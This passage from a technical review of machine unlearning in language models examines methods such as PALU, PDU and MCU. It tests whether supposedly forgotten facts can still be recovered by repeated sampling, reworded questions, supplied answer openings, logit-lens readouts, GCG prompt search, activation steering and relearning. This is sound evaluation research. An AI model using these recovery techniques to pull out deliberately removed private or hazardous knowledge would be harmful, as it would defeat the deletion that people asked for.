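This can catch synonyms and different sentence structures without anyone having to predict them. On TOFU, it lowered leakage in 128 samples from GradDiff's 0.835 to 0.041. The resulting model scored 0.397 on retained questions, slightly above the original model's 0.369. The whole process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

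But RULE's leakage is also far below the retain model's 0.622. The procedure doesn't distinguish a remembered answer from a lucky guess, so it trains the model to avoid both. Someone with access to a comparable model could notice that one plausible answer never appears. The same entailment model selects the training examples and gives the final score, and training and testing use the same 400 questions. RULE may therefore have partly trained the model to avoid wording that this scorer detects, in reply to questions phrased this way.

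RULE's results on MUSE are weaker. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied it to the BLUR-NPO model, where it lowered leakage in 128 samples from 0.79 to 0.68. In a single sample, leakage rose slightly, and the score on retained questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

Scholten and colleagues propose a fix that lowers entropy on the forget set, whereas PALU raises it. They add an entropy penalty to NPO so that the model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a forget-set question. If that answer is wrong, sampling 64 times reveals little more than sampling once. A smaller term with the opposite sign keeps answers to other questions varied. They can also set the temperature to zero whenever the model is very confident in an answer. In their experiments, a stronger penalty reduced the variation in leakage on forget-set questions almost to zero.

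When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the same penalty, NPO+ENT leaked slightly more than plain NPO. But they trained NPO+ENT with a tenth of the learning rate they list for NPO, and it also leaked more under greedy decoding, so their version may have unlearned less to begin with.

None of these sampling experiments tested PALU or any other form of top-K flattening, and Zhai and colleagues report no test with repeated samples. In theory, flattening should resist repeated sampling well. If 5,000 tokens shared the probability equally, each would have a probability of at most 1/5,000, so the correct first token would appear in a set of 64 samples at most about 1.3% of the time.

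The trained model's probabilities may be much less even than that. In two of the six answers that Zhai and colleagues print, the suppressed part begins with "everybody's", once in place of an author's name and once in place of a father's job, so the same token seems to rank first at different flattened positions. The printed answers don't show how far that token leads or how likely the correct token still is.

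### Does blocking the first tokens block the rest?

PALU flattens only the first three tokens of each sensitive span, on the theory that a wrong start diverts the rest. The probability of the full answer is

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})$$

Lowering the first factor, the probability of the answer's opening, is enough to make the answer rare. But if the second factor, the probability of the rest given that opening, stays high, the model can finish the answer whenever the opening appears, by chance or because the user supplies it. If the opening has a probability of 0.01 and the rest follows with a probability of 0.9, the probability that the full answer appears at least once in 64 samples is 0.44. If unlearning had also lowered the second factor to 0.1, that probability would be 0.06.

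Zhai and colleagues tested different choices of tokens on Llama 2 7B, using the 5 per cent TOFU split:

| Tokens suppressed | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| First three sensitive tokens | 0.7126 | 0.6238 |
| Three random tokens | 0.1123 | 0.6031 |
| All tokens | 0.6284 | 0.6086 |

The difference between 0.7126 and 0.6284 corresponds to one question out of 200, as in the earlier comparison with NPO. The random choice is clearly worse, by about ten questions, but it still passes the usual 0.05 threshold.

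The random tokens may be a weak comparison. Zhai and colleagues don't say whether they drew them from the sensitive spans or from the whole answer. Only 27.5% of answer tokens are sensitive, so three tokens drawn from the whole answer would include no sensitive ones about 38% of the time. In that case, the result would mainly show that unlearning should target sensitive tokens, not that the first ones matter most.

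Three tokens also cover at least half of a typical sensitive span in TOFU, and results on Llama 2 13B suggest that the number of tokens covered matters. Forget quality was 0.2521 when PALU flattened one token, 0.5028 with three, and 0.5779 with either five or all of them. If blocking the first token were enough to block the rest, flattening one token should have worked as well as flattening five.

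Forget quality also can't show whether a model can still complete an answer once the opening is in place. The truth ratio uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, each calculated as if the earlier tokens were already correct. Suppose one model gives the first three tokens of a six-token answer a probability of 0.001 each and the last three 0.9 each, while a second model gives all six 0.03. Both average 0.03. But given the first three tokens, the first model completes the answer 73% of the time and the second almost never does.

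Reisizadeh and colleagues found that one sensitive token can make the tokens after it likely. They drew 500 answers to each MUSE news question from an unlearned model and examined the answers that leaked. In one example, the correct answer was £45.50, the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the digit "4" had an average probability of 0.18, but the final "0" had a probability of 0.86.

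This example is based on only two leaked answers. The last digit is also a poor test of memory, because almost any model that has written "£45.5" will add a zero. As with the bus route, a comparison with the retrained model's probabilities for the same tokens would show how much of the increase comes from remembering the article.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked an unlearned Llama 2 7B model for the full names of TOFU authors, such as the one born in Kuwait City on a particular date. The model had largely stopped giving the names, but when they supplied the answer's opening words, up to "is", it completed the name correctly about 90% of the time.

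Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into a template (the words that many answers share) and keywords (such as the name). TOFU asks for each author's name in much the same way, so the template appears repeatedly in the forget set. As training continued, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name, so the model mainly became less likely to begin the sentence and could still complete it.

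They then used GPT-4o to reword the questions before unlearning, and training suppressed the template and the name about equally. When they supplied the opening words again, the success rate was 0.3 after 25 training steps and zero after that. The target set covers only ten authors, so the first unlearned model's success rate of 0.9 means about nine names. But the names are hard to guess, so this is still good evidence that the model had kept them.

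Yoon and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB, but don't say which one they used for this experiment. None is a form of top-K flattening. PALU should be less vulnerable to this weakness, because ordinary words such as "The author's full name is" would lead the model straight to a position where PALU has suppressed the answer.

PALU might have a similar weakness three tokens later, because the model could still complete a long name once it has the start. Zhai and colleagues could test this by giving the model and the retain model the correct opening, then comparing the probabilities they assign to the later tokens. They don't report such a test, so their claim that suppressing the prefix severs the link to the rest of the answer remains unproven.

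### Rewording the question

A different question can also lead to the same fact. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, UGBench, to test this. They applied 13 unlearning methods to two models, with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The questions came from TOFU, the Harry Potter books and ZsRE, a set of facts for testing methods of editing a model's knowledge.

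If the forget set contains "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", with the answer "Prince William", UGBench also covers questions like these:

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrased | Which person is Prince Charles's son? |
| Different name for the subject | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? |
| Reversed | Who is the father of Prince William? |
| One further step | When is Prince Charles' son's birthday? |

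Wang and colleagues found that existing methods consistently failed to generalize to such questions, because the models could still recall paraphrased answers and, according to the paper, their middle layers still held the target facts. Recall of paraphrased answers is a problem for any method that suppresses only one wording.

A correct answer to a rephrased question is strong evidence that the model still has the fact. How to interpret a correct answer to a reversed or one-step question depends on how much a deletion request should cover. A model that never saw the sentence about Prince Charles's son could still learn who Prince William's father is from many other documents. For invented authors, a retain model provides the standard for forgetting, but for real people someone has to decide which related facts should be removed.

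Wang and colleagues also propose a method called PERMU, which tries to suppress every token related to a fact:

1. It finds the words in the question that most affect the model's answer, such as the subject's name.
2. It adds random noise to the model's internal representation of those words, which makes the fact harder to recall.
3. It subtracts the original next-token distribution from the one produced with the noise, so tokens related to the fact receive low scores.
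4. It trains the model to match the result.

PERMU doesn't need a fixed K, because the noise shows which tokens depend on the fact. A token that ranks high only for grammatical reasons should keep its rank. Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 50.40% in forgetting the target facts and up to 40.73% in forgetting related ones.

UNPACT, another study of unlearned models, likewise found that knowledge can still be recovered by changing the wording of the prompt. Zhong, Yang and Zhu's tests with reworded Harry Potter questions showed the same for DUET, which trains on the top K logits but doesn't flatten them.

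UGBench came out before PALU and doesn't include it, so the nearest test of top-K flattening is the one Xu, Qu and colleagues ran on RWKU. Questions designed to draw out forgotten facts recovered no more from PALU's model than the average question did, but about half of the original overlap with correct answers remained for both.

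## Is the knowledge still stored inside the model?

Sampling and rewording test what a model can write, but a fact could also remain in the layers before the last one. How hard the fact is to remove depends partly on how many parts of the network supplied it.

### Several sources for one answer

Llama, GPT and similar models build the final vector by addition. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the total after the last layer is the final vector. Since the map from that vector to the logits is linear, each component makes its own contribution to every logit. Ignoring a final rescaling, the logit of token $a$ is the sum over all components $c$:

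$$z_a = \sum_c z_a^{(c)}$$

A model stores a fact redundantly when several components support the same answer. Each component may be enough to produce the answer alone, or may add only part of the evidence. In the toy model below, two components respond to "The Colosseum is in the country of". The values are illustrative.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which responds to "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
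| B, which responds to "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A scores Italy and Rome equally, and B does the same for Italy and Spain. Their combined scores put Italy two points ahead of both Rome and Spain, which gives it a probability of 79% if these are the only three tokens.

Now suppose the model also has an exact copy of A. The totals become 6, 4 and 2. Removing either copy returns them to 4, 2 and 2, so Italy still leads by two points. Removing both leaves only B, and Italy ties with Spain. To a researcher who removed one component at a time, neither copy would seem to matter. Later components could also respond to a removal by contributing more, which is called self-repair and would hide the effect in the same way.

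Suppression can leave the model's knowledge intact. Training could leave A and B as they are and add a component that contributes −5 to Italy. The totals would then be −1, 2 and 2, so the model would never write "Italy" under greedy decoding. But A would still connect the Colosseum with Italy, and "Rome" would now be tied for the highest total, so the model could still reveal the country by writing "Rome".

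A model can word a fact in several ways even if it stores the fact only once. If a single component connects the Colosseum with Italy, the model might write "Italy", "the Italian Republic" or "the country whose capital is Rome". Removing that component would stop all three, while suppressing the token "Italy" would leave the other two. So if the answer leaks after a reworded question, the model may still have only one copy of the fact. To show that the fact is stored redundantly, a researcher has to disable components separately and together, and check when the answer disappears.

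### How a model adds up a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found this kind of addition in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and calculated how much each component contributed to each logit. They also divided each attention head's contribution according to the words it had copied information from. Four kinds of component supported the correct answer:

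- Subject heads read the name and raise facts about it, such as Italy and Rome for the Colosseum.
- Relation heads read "country of" and raise many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads read both and combine the two effects.
- MLPs raise many answers of the right type.

A head counted as a subject head if, on average, the name contributed more than ten times as much as the relation words to the head's support for the right answer. Relation heads had the opposite ratio. Most of these components could not have produced the right answer on their own.

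Subject heads also supply facts that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still substantially raised the logit of "basketball". Training a model not to write "basketball" after a question about Jordan's sport might therefore leave in place a head that raises the word's logit after questions about his nationality.

Chughtai and colleagues worked with a small, hand-written set of facts and used only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. None of these models had gone through unlearning, so the results describe how models normally recall facts. They make it plausible that blocking one component would leave others that still make the answer more likely.

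But four kinds of support aren't four copies of the fact. A relation head raises the score of "Italy" after "country of" even when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, so it holds no information about the Colosseum. The subject heads may also depend on a shared source. Earlier work that Chughtai and colleagues build on suggests that early MLPs look up facts about a subject as soon as the model has processed its name, and that attention heads then copy the relevant facts from the name's position.

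If many heads depend on one lookup, disabling one head would leave the others working, but removing the fact from the early MLPs would leave all of them without it. A loss on the output logits, such as PALU's, doesn't determine which part of the model changes. Its gradient reaches every layer, so training could weaken the lookup or keep it and cancel its effect in later layers.

### Reading the answer from earlier layers

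The logit lens can help to tell these outcomes apart. It applies the unembedding matrix to the running total at any layer, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary at that layer. If the unwanted answer ranks high in the middle layers and low at the end, the network has probably retrieved the fact and then suppressed it.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used this test in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* on facts they had tried to delete from GPT-J, Llama 2 and GPT2-XL. Their main deletion methods were ROME, which edits one MLP, and MEMIT, which edits several. They tried to delete one fact at a time, and used only facts that the model knew and whose answers were a single token.

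They count a fact as recovered if the correct answer is in a small set of candidates. With $N$ facts, correct answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$ of size $B$, the success rate is

$$\text{Success@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the set contains the answer and 0 otherwise. Patil and colleagues mainly use sets of 20 because, they argue, a short list can do as much harm as one answer. Someone may be able to check 20 passwords, or write to 20 possible email addresses. And a person who has asked a company to delete their address may not be satisfied if the model still produces it in a list of 20.

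One test takes the four highest-ranked tokens from each of five middle layers. Another looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply between one layer and the next, because a suppressed answer may rise and then fall. Against ROME on GPT-J, this second measure found the answer 38% of the time with 20 candidates and 18% with only one. The table gives results for the top-ranked tokens, and for 20 sampled answers to reworded questions:

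| Method and training goal | Layers, CounterFact | Layers, zsRE | Reworded, CounterFact | Reworded, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, write a meaningless word | 37% | 37% | 29% | 13% |
| ROME, lower the correct answer | 22% | 41% | 23% | 16% |
| ROME, flatten the layers' rankings | 2% | 3% | 28% | 19% |
| MEMIT, write a meaningless word | 67% | 89% | 49% | 29% |
| MEMIT, lower the correct answer | 39% | 43% | 34% | 22% |
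| MEMIT, flatten the layers' rankings | 34% | 40% | 51% | 30% |

CounterFact and zsRE are collections of short facts. Of the three goals, lowering the correct answer's probability is the closest to suppressing a single token, and it often left the answer ranked near the top at an earlier layer. Flattening the probabilities is closer to what Zhai, Entesari and their colleagues do, but Patil and colleagues raised the entropy of the logit-lens probabilities at many layers as well as at the output.

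With ROME, flattening those layers removed nearly all the visible traces, but reworded questions still recovered about as many CounterFact answers as they did from a model trained to write a meaningless word. The flattening applied to the layers' responses to one prompt, and a reworded prompt produces different vectors from which the model can still retrieve the fact. The absence of visible traces in an earlier layer for one question is therefore weak evidence that the weights no longer hold the fact.

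These results also complicate the case for editing the lookup. ROME changes GPT-J's MLP at layer 6, in the early part of the network where the lookup is supposed to happen, yet the answer was easiest to find at layers 17 to 21. Either the edit left much of the original lookup in place and added something that overrode it later, or other layers had looked up the same fact. Only the second explanation would mean that the lookup is redundant, and the logit lens can't distinguish between the two.

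The candidate measure could count a fact as stored even if the network had lost everything about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads raise the scores of many countries after "country of", so a list of 20 high-ranking tokens could contain the right one anyway. A fairer baseline would use the same prompts with an unfamiliar subject and count how often the original answer still appears. Picking 20 of GPT-J's 50,400 possible tokens at random is too easy a baseline, because it would almost never include the answer. The 18% success rate with a single candidate is harder to explain by relation heads alone, because a single candidate can include only one country.

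The logit lens can also miss a fact that the model has retrieved. Earlier layers may represent the fact in a form that later layers have to convert before the unembedding matrix can decode it. The answer would then rank low in the earlier layers.

### Why the bottom of the ranking matters

Unlearning can push a token so far down the model's ranking that its low position reveals it. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so a list of the 100 lowest-ranked tokens narrows the search by a factor of about 1,300, the same as a list of the 100 highest-ranked.

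If gradient ascent has pushed "Historical" to last place in the Carmen Montenegro example, someone who reads the lowest-ranked tokens will find a plausible genre among tokens that make no sense as answers. They would have no such clue if "Historical" were ranked in the middle.

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, therefore have a sound reason to check both ends of the ranking in every layer. Their own unlearning method aims for a rank far from both. It works on the two rarest tokens in a piece of sensitive text, such as an email address:

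1. It finds the layers where one of these tokens ranks too high.
2. Within each layer's MLP, it finds weights that are active for the prompt and support the token. To see which tokens a set of weights supports, it multiplies them by the unembedding matrix.
3. It lowers the token's score in the result and converts the scores back into weights.
4. It repeats this until the token has fallen far enough, to about 750th place in each edited layer of Llama 3 8B.

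The conversion in step 3 is approximate, for the same reason that a final vector can't produce every combination of logits.

Ashuach and colleagues score a token by its rank divided by 100, with a maximum of 1. A token in 30th place scores 0.3, and anything outside the top 100 scores 1. Since someone needs both rare tokens to recover the text, they use the higher of the two scores. For the internal test they also count from the bottom of the ranking, and take the lowest score from any layer. These are the average scores on email addresses, out of 100:

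| Model and method | Score at the output | Lowest score in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, REVS | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, REVS | 97.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.2 | 79.6 |

On GPT-J, the output made unlearning look more complete than it was. REVS had pushed the sensitive tokens almost entirely out of the top 100 at the output, but some earlier layer still ranked them closer to the top or bottom of its ranking. On Llama 3, the earlier layers revealed no more than the output did. So such hidden traces are not inevitable, and results from GPT-J may not carry over to newer models. But Llama 3's output scores were much lower, which left less room for an earlier layer to score lower still.

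Before any unlearning, the logit-lens score was 0, so that test clearly detects an address the model still recites. Another test, which looks for the tokens whose logits change most between layers, finds little even when the model still has the information. The original Llama 3 scored 91.2 on emails and 96.8 on invented social security numbers. A high score on this test after unlearning is therefore almost no evidence that the information was removed.

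PALU lowers the scores of thousands of tokens together, so the correct token is unlikely to be the single lowest-scoring one at the output. But PALU's loss doesn't prevent this in earlier layers.

### The shape of what a model knows

A fact may leave traces in a model other than a high-ranking token. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) looks for these traces by comparing the model's internal response to a question with its response to an anonymized version, which might, for example, replace Harry Potter's name with another. Subtracting one response vector from the other should cancel most of the effect of grammar and leave what the model associates with the name.

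Their idea is that these differences should point in similar directions across many questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. They divide the questions into ten groups, find each group's average direction and calculate

$$\text{AUSS} = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine between pairs of groups. The cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. An average of 0.9 gives an AUSS of 0.2, a tight cluster, and an average of 0.1 gives 1.8.

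The measure separated 96 questions about Harry Potter from 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested, with an average difference in AUSS of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. But knowledge may not explain all of this difference. The Harry Potter questions share one fictional world and many of the same names, while the 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors. The anonymization replaces names by a fixed rule, so repeatedly replacing the same name could produce similar vectors even in a model that knew nothing about that name.

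Peleg and colleagues say that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows, because retraining a large model without the relevant text is too expensive. This is true of Harry Potter, but a cleaner comparison is feasible with TOFU. Researchers could ask the same questions of a model fine-tuned on TOFU's authors and a retain model. If AUSS still differed clearly between the two models, neither the subject matter nor the replaced names could explain the difference.

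They also applied five unlearning methods to three models. Gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B reduced the overlap with correct answers to zero but left AUSS almost unchanged. RMU, which trains on internal activations, changed AUSS more noticeably. So a model can stop giving correct answers while the shape of its internal response to the subject stays nearly the same.

Whether that shape predicts recovery is less clear. Peleg and colleagues compared it with four ways of recovering or detecting forgotten material:

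| Recovery test | What it does | Relation to scattered vectors |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Puts related examples in the prompt | Less recovery (correlation −0.51) |
| GCG | Searches for extra text that draws out the answer | More recovery (correlation 0.45) |
| Activation steering | Adds a direction to the model's internal vectors | More recovery (correlation 0.48) |
| Membership inference | Predicts whether the text was in the training data | No reliable relation |

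These correlations use different measures of scatter, and each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The change of sign is a bigger problem, because if scattered vectors meant that the model had lost the knowledge, every kind of recovery should become harder. Peleg and colleagues suggest that in-context examples need one coherent direction, while a search or an intervention has more directions to use when the vectors are scattered. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation. For now, their measure can show that an internal pattern has survived, but it can't serve as a single score for how much a model still knows.

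### When a readable trace is not in use

A trace in an earlier layer shows that the network's vectors contain information about the answer, but not that the network uses that information to answer questions. In the Colosseum example, component A still points to Italy after suppression, but another component cancels it, and the trace might not affect the network's answer to any prompt.

In experiments by Peleg and colleagues, gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B left the internal pattern nearly unchanged, but GCG recovered no correct answers, steering performed close to chance, and in-context examples made almost no difference. The pattern may reflect familiarity with the subject's name rather than knowledge of the facts in the questions. Or the facts may still be stored in a model too damaged to express them, since gradient ascent often reduces output to repeated symbols.

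An intervention can test whether the network uses a trace. For example, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of the strongest of their relation heads with activity from other prompts. Performance didn't fall on average, so those heads didn't depend on the subject in any way that mattered.

Researchers could do the same with a suppressed fact by replacing the vector that the unlearned model computes at "Carmen Montenegro" with the retain model's vector for the same words. Both models start from the same pretrained weights, so their vectors should be similar enough to exchange. If reworded questions then stopped revealing her genre, the model must have been using information in that vector. If they still revealed it, either the model wasn't using the trace or it had another source. Replacing several traces together would help separate these possibilities.

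Someone with the weights can read a trace of the knowledge directly, so the trace can count as residual knowledge even if the model doesn't use it. It matters to a chat user only if some prompt makes the model use it.

### What relearning can show

Researchers can also look for stored knowledge by training the model further. If a small amount of training brings back many facts, the weights probably still held them. But if researchers retrain the model on "Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction" and it then answers correctly, it may have learned the fact from the retraining.

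In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a control from Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They split the forget set into two parts, chosen so that knowing one reveals as little as possible about the other. After unlearning both, they retrain the model on the part with 80% of the material and test it on the remaining 20%, so the retraining data never contains the tested answers.

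They ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of questions, on cybersecurity, biology, and the years of twentieth-century events. These are the results for cybersecurity, where the original model scored 57.6%:

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
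| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

MLP Breaking trains the MLPs to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones, on the theory that MLPs store facts. By itself, it was no more durable than RMU. This is further reason to doubt that targeting the components that store a fact is enough to remove it, although the comparison doesn't isolate the early MLPs.

The results on dates are the hardest to explain as new learning. RMU reduced accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%, and retraining on other events brought it back to 64.3%. Learning when one event happened shouldn't teach a model when an unrelated event happened. It is much more likely that unlearning had suppressed recall of dates in general, and retraining reversed this.

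Even with this control, retraining could teach the model a general skill, such as choosing sensibly among multiple-choice options, that would also raise its score on unseen questions. Training a retain model on the same 80% would measure this effect. Any improvement in the unlearned model beyond the retain model's would be evidence that the knowledge survived. This comparison is easy with invented authors but difficult with cybersecurity, which models learn from their original training data.

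Another way to rule out new learning is to train the model on unrelated text, which can't teach it the forgotten facts. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chongyu Fan and colleagues which found that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. Yoon and colleagues' work on sentence templates suggests one way this could happen. If unlearning mostly suppresses the opening words of an answer, any text that makes those words likely again may bring back the rest.

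### Why relearning works so quickly

Xiao and colleagues trace the problem to directions that many facts share. They collected the MLPs' outputs on the forget set and found the directions along which these vectors vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation, and the others each accounted for very little.

Gradient ascent made most of its changes along the dominant directions, and the other unlearning losses they examined behaved in the same way. They then measured how much of each change relearning reversed. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are a vector in the original, unlearned and relearned models, the recovery along direction $v$ is

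$$\text{recovery} = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v}$$

A value of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change, and 0 means it reversed none of it. Recovery was often above 0.9 along the dominant directions and much lower along the minor ones.

Their theory predicts that after $T$ relearning steps, recovery along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

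for some constant $c$. Suppose relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction. The formula predicts that it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats training as approximately linear, and assumes that the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

Retraining on some facts can restore others even if the model doesn't keep several copies of each. If unlearning moves a whole group of vectors in one shared direction, a few examples are enough to move the group back. The details that distinguish one fact from another may never have changed. Relearning is therefore good evidence of suppression but not of redundant storage.

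The last two methods in the table try to avoid the shared directions. CIR removes them from each training update, and Xiao and colleagues' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes them from the vectors before calculating the loss. To check that the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues also tried removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead. Accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed, 36.9% with middle-ranking ones removed and 37.6% with random ones removed.

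The size of MCU's improvement depends on the baseline. Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gain in accuracy during relearning, which MCU cut from 17.0 points to 5.7. But the questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the model without MCU started at 20.2%. Some of its gain was only a return to guessing. Measured from 25%, MCU cut the gain from about 12 points to 7, which is still a clear improvement.

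One version of MCU scored 25.6% on biology before relearning and 24.2% after, compared with 64.0% for the original model. The two MCU scores are at the level of guessing, so retraining on 80% of the material did not measurably restore knowledge of the rest. The model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1 to 64.7. Xiao and colleagues note that other ways of recovering knowledge, such as adversarial prompts, need separate tests.

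PALU's loss acts on the output logits and doesn't steer training away from the shared directions. Gradient ascent also acts on the output, and it changed mainly those directions, so PALU may be just as easy to reverse. To test this directly, one could retrain a PALU model on 16 of the 20 forgotten TOFU authors, test it on the other four, and compare it with a retain model trained on the same 16.

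## Would flattening more tokens, or aiming at another distribution, remove more?

If a fact survives PALU, a developer could flatten more tokens or train towards a different distribution. Most losses that flatten or edit the output have a target distribution, at which training would stop. When a method flattens the whole vocabulary, its target gives every token the same probability. But unlearning should reproduce a retain model, whose probabilities are far from equal.

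### What not knowing looks like

Suppose an invented author was born in Lisbon, and a model has to continue "She was born in". Its vocabulary is simplified to 1,000 tokens, of which four are cities and the other 996 are tokens such as "swims" that make no sense here and are equally likely. The values are illustrative, and the last column gives the KL divergence with the retain model as the reference. A lower number means the predictions are closer to those of a model that doesn't know where she was born.

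| Distribution | Lisbon | Porto | London | Paris | Other 996 tokens together | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.21 |
| Retain model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Uniform over the vocabulary | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 5.64 |
| Uniform over the top 4 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Only "Lisbon" reduced to chance | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

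The retain model was not trained on text about this author, but it has learned that a place comes next and that some cities are more common than others. It makes "Paris" about 30,000 times as likely as "swims".

By this measure, the uniform distribution is further from the retain model than the original model is, even though the original knows the answer. The exact figures depend on the example, but the divergence from a retain model to the uniform distribution is always

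$$\log V - H$$

where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the retain model's entropy. For Llama 3.1, log V is 11.8. Xu, Qu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.96 when a model had to complete invented facts. If they used natural logarithms, the uniform distribution is about 7.8 away from real ignorance.

The retain models in the TOFU experiments of Zhai and colleagues don't produce flat distributions either. Exact memorization, one of the scores in these experiments, is the share of an answer's tokens that match the model's predictions. The Llama 3.1 retain model scores 0.62 on answers it never saw, because grammar and the question make many of the words predictable. Zhai and colleagues mark lower scores as better, but PALU's score of 0.59 on Llama 2 is already below the retain model's 0.67.

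In the example, flattening only the top four tokens comes closest to the retain model, because it keeps the cities more probable than the verbs. This works only if the four cities keep their combined probability. With PALU's common value and the other 996 logits fixed, the cities would become only as probable as "swims", which would make the distribution uniform again. A larger K has a similar effect even with a better common value, because once the top-K set includes every plausible city, it can only add tokens that a retain model would rank far below them.

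### Flattening the whole vocabulary

PDU, the method of Entesari and colleagues, aims for the uniform distribution. At each position in a forget-set answer, its loss is the squared gap between the highest logit and the average logit:

$$\left(\max_k z_k - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k} z_k\right)^2$$

The loss is zero only when all the logits are equal. Entesari and colleagues prove that if the gap is at most δ, no token's probability can exceed

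$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-\delta V/(V-1)}}$$

With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, a gap of 15 still allows a probability as high as 0.96, a gap of 10 allows 0.15, and a gap of 5 allows only 0.001. PALU's averaged loss does not guarantee such a limit. In the earlier case of one token 10 points above 4,999 others, PALU's loss was only 0.02, while PDU's would be about 100.

The guarantee covers only the top of the ranking. If one token scored 50 points below the average, the others would have to rise by only 0.0004 each to balance it. That would barely change the loss, so the loss doesn't rule out the conspicuously low ranks that REVS is designed to avoid.

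PDU's target covers the whole vocabulary, but each training step pushes down only the token that currently ranks first and raises every other token very slightly. If the gap is g, the loss has a derivative of about 2g for the highest logit and −2g/V for each of the others. Once "Porto" overtakes "Lisbon", the loss pushes down "Porto" instead. PALU's run with K = 1, by contrast, kept pushing on the token that the original model had ranked first. So a loss that acts on few tokens at each step can still deal with synonyms if it switches to whichever tokens become most likely.

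PDU also differs from PALU in how it protects other knowledge, which is one reason comparing the two can't isolate the effect of K. In PDU, a developer sets a limit on the retain-set loss, slightly above the original model's loss. The weight on the retain-set loss rises while that loss is above the limit and falls, possibly to zero, while it is below.

Entesari and colleagues measure forgetting with a score that combines the truth ratio, how improbable the answer is and how little it overlaps with the correct text. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 10% of the TOFU authors to forget, the score was 0.013 before unlearning, 0.693 for the retrained model and 0.960 for PDU. Higher scores count as better, so PDU beat the other methods by scoring well above the retrained model. They also report that the model stops making coherent predictions on the forget set.

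The same paper argues that this kind of overshoot, pushing the forget loss below the retrained model's level, can make the data easier to relearn because forgetting isn't uniform. Entesari and colleagues didn't test relearning, so it is unclear whether their method has this problem.

If flattening more tokens removed more knowledge, PDU should leave less than PALU on MUSE. Zhai and colleagues ran both:

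| Model | Forgotten knowledge | Verbatim overlap | Retained knowledge | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, retain model | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.56 | −4.7 |
| News, PDU | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.40 | −99.7 |
| News, PALU | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 | −45.9 |
| Books, retain model | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 8.2 |
| Books, PDU | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −76.2 |
| Books, PALU | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.62 | −55.8 |

On the news articles, the two methods left almost the same amount of knowledge, but PDU removed more verbatim text and did more damage to what the model should have kept. On the books, PDU destroyed nearly everything, so its low scores there don't show selective forgetting. The team that developed PALU ran these tests, but Entesari and colleagues, in their own tests, also found a retained score of 0.40 for PDU on the news articles.

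### Reducing only the answer to chance

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, leave every logit except the answer's unchanged in their target. They lower the answer token t to

$$\tilde z_t = \log\left(\frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{i \neq t} e^{z_i}\right)$$

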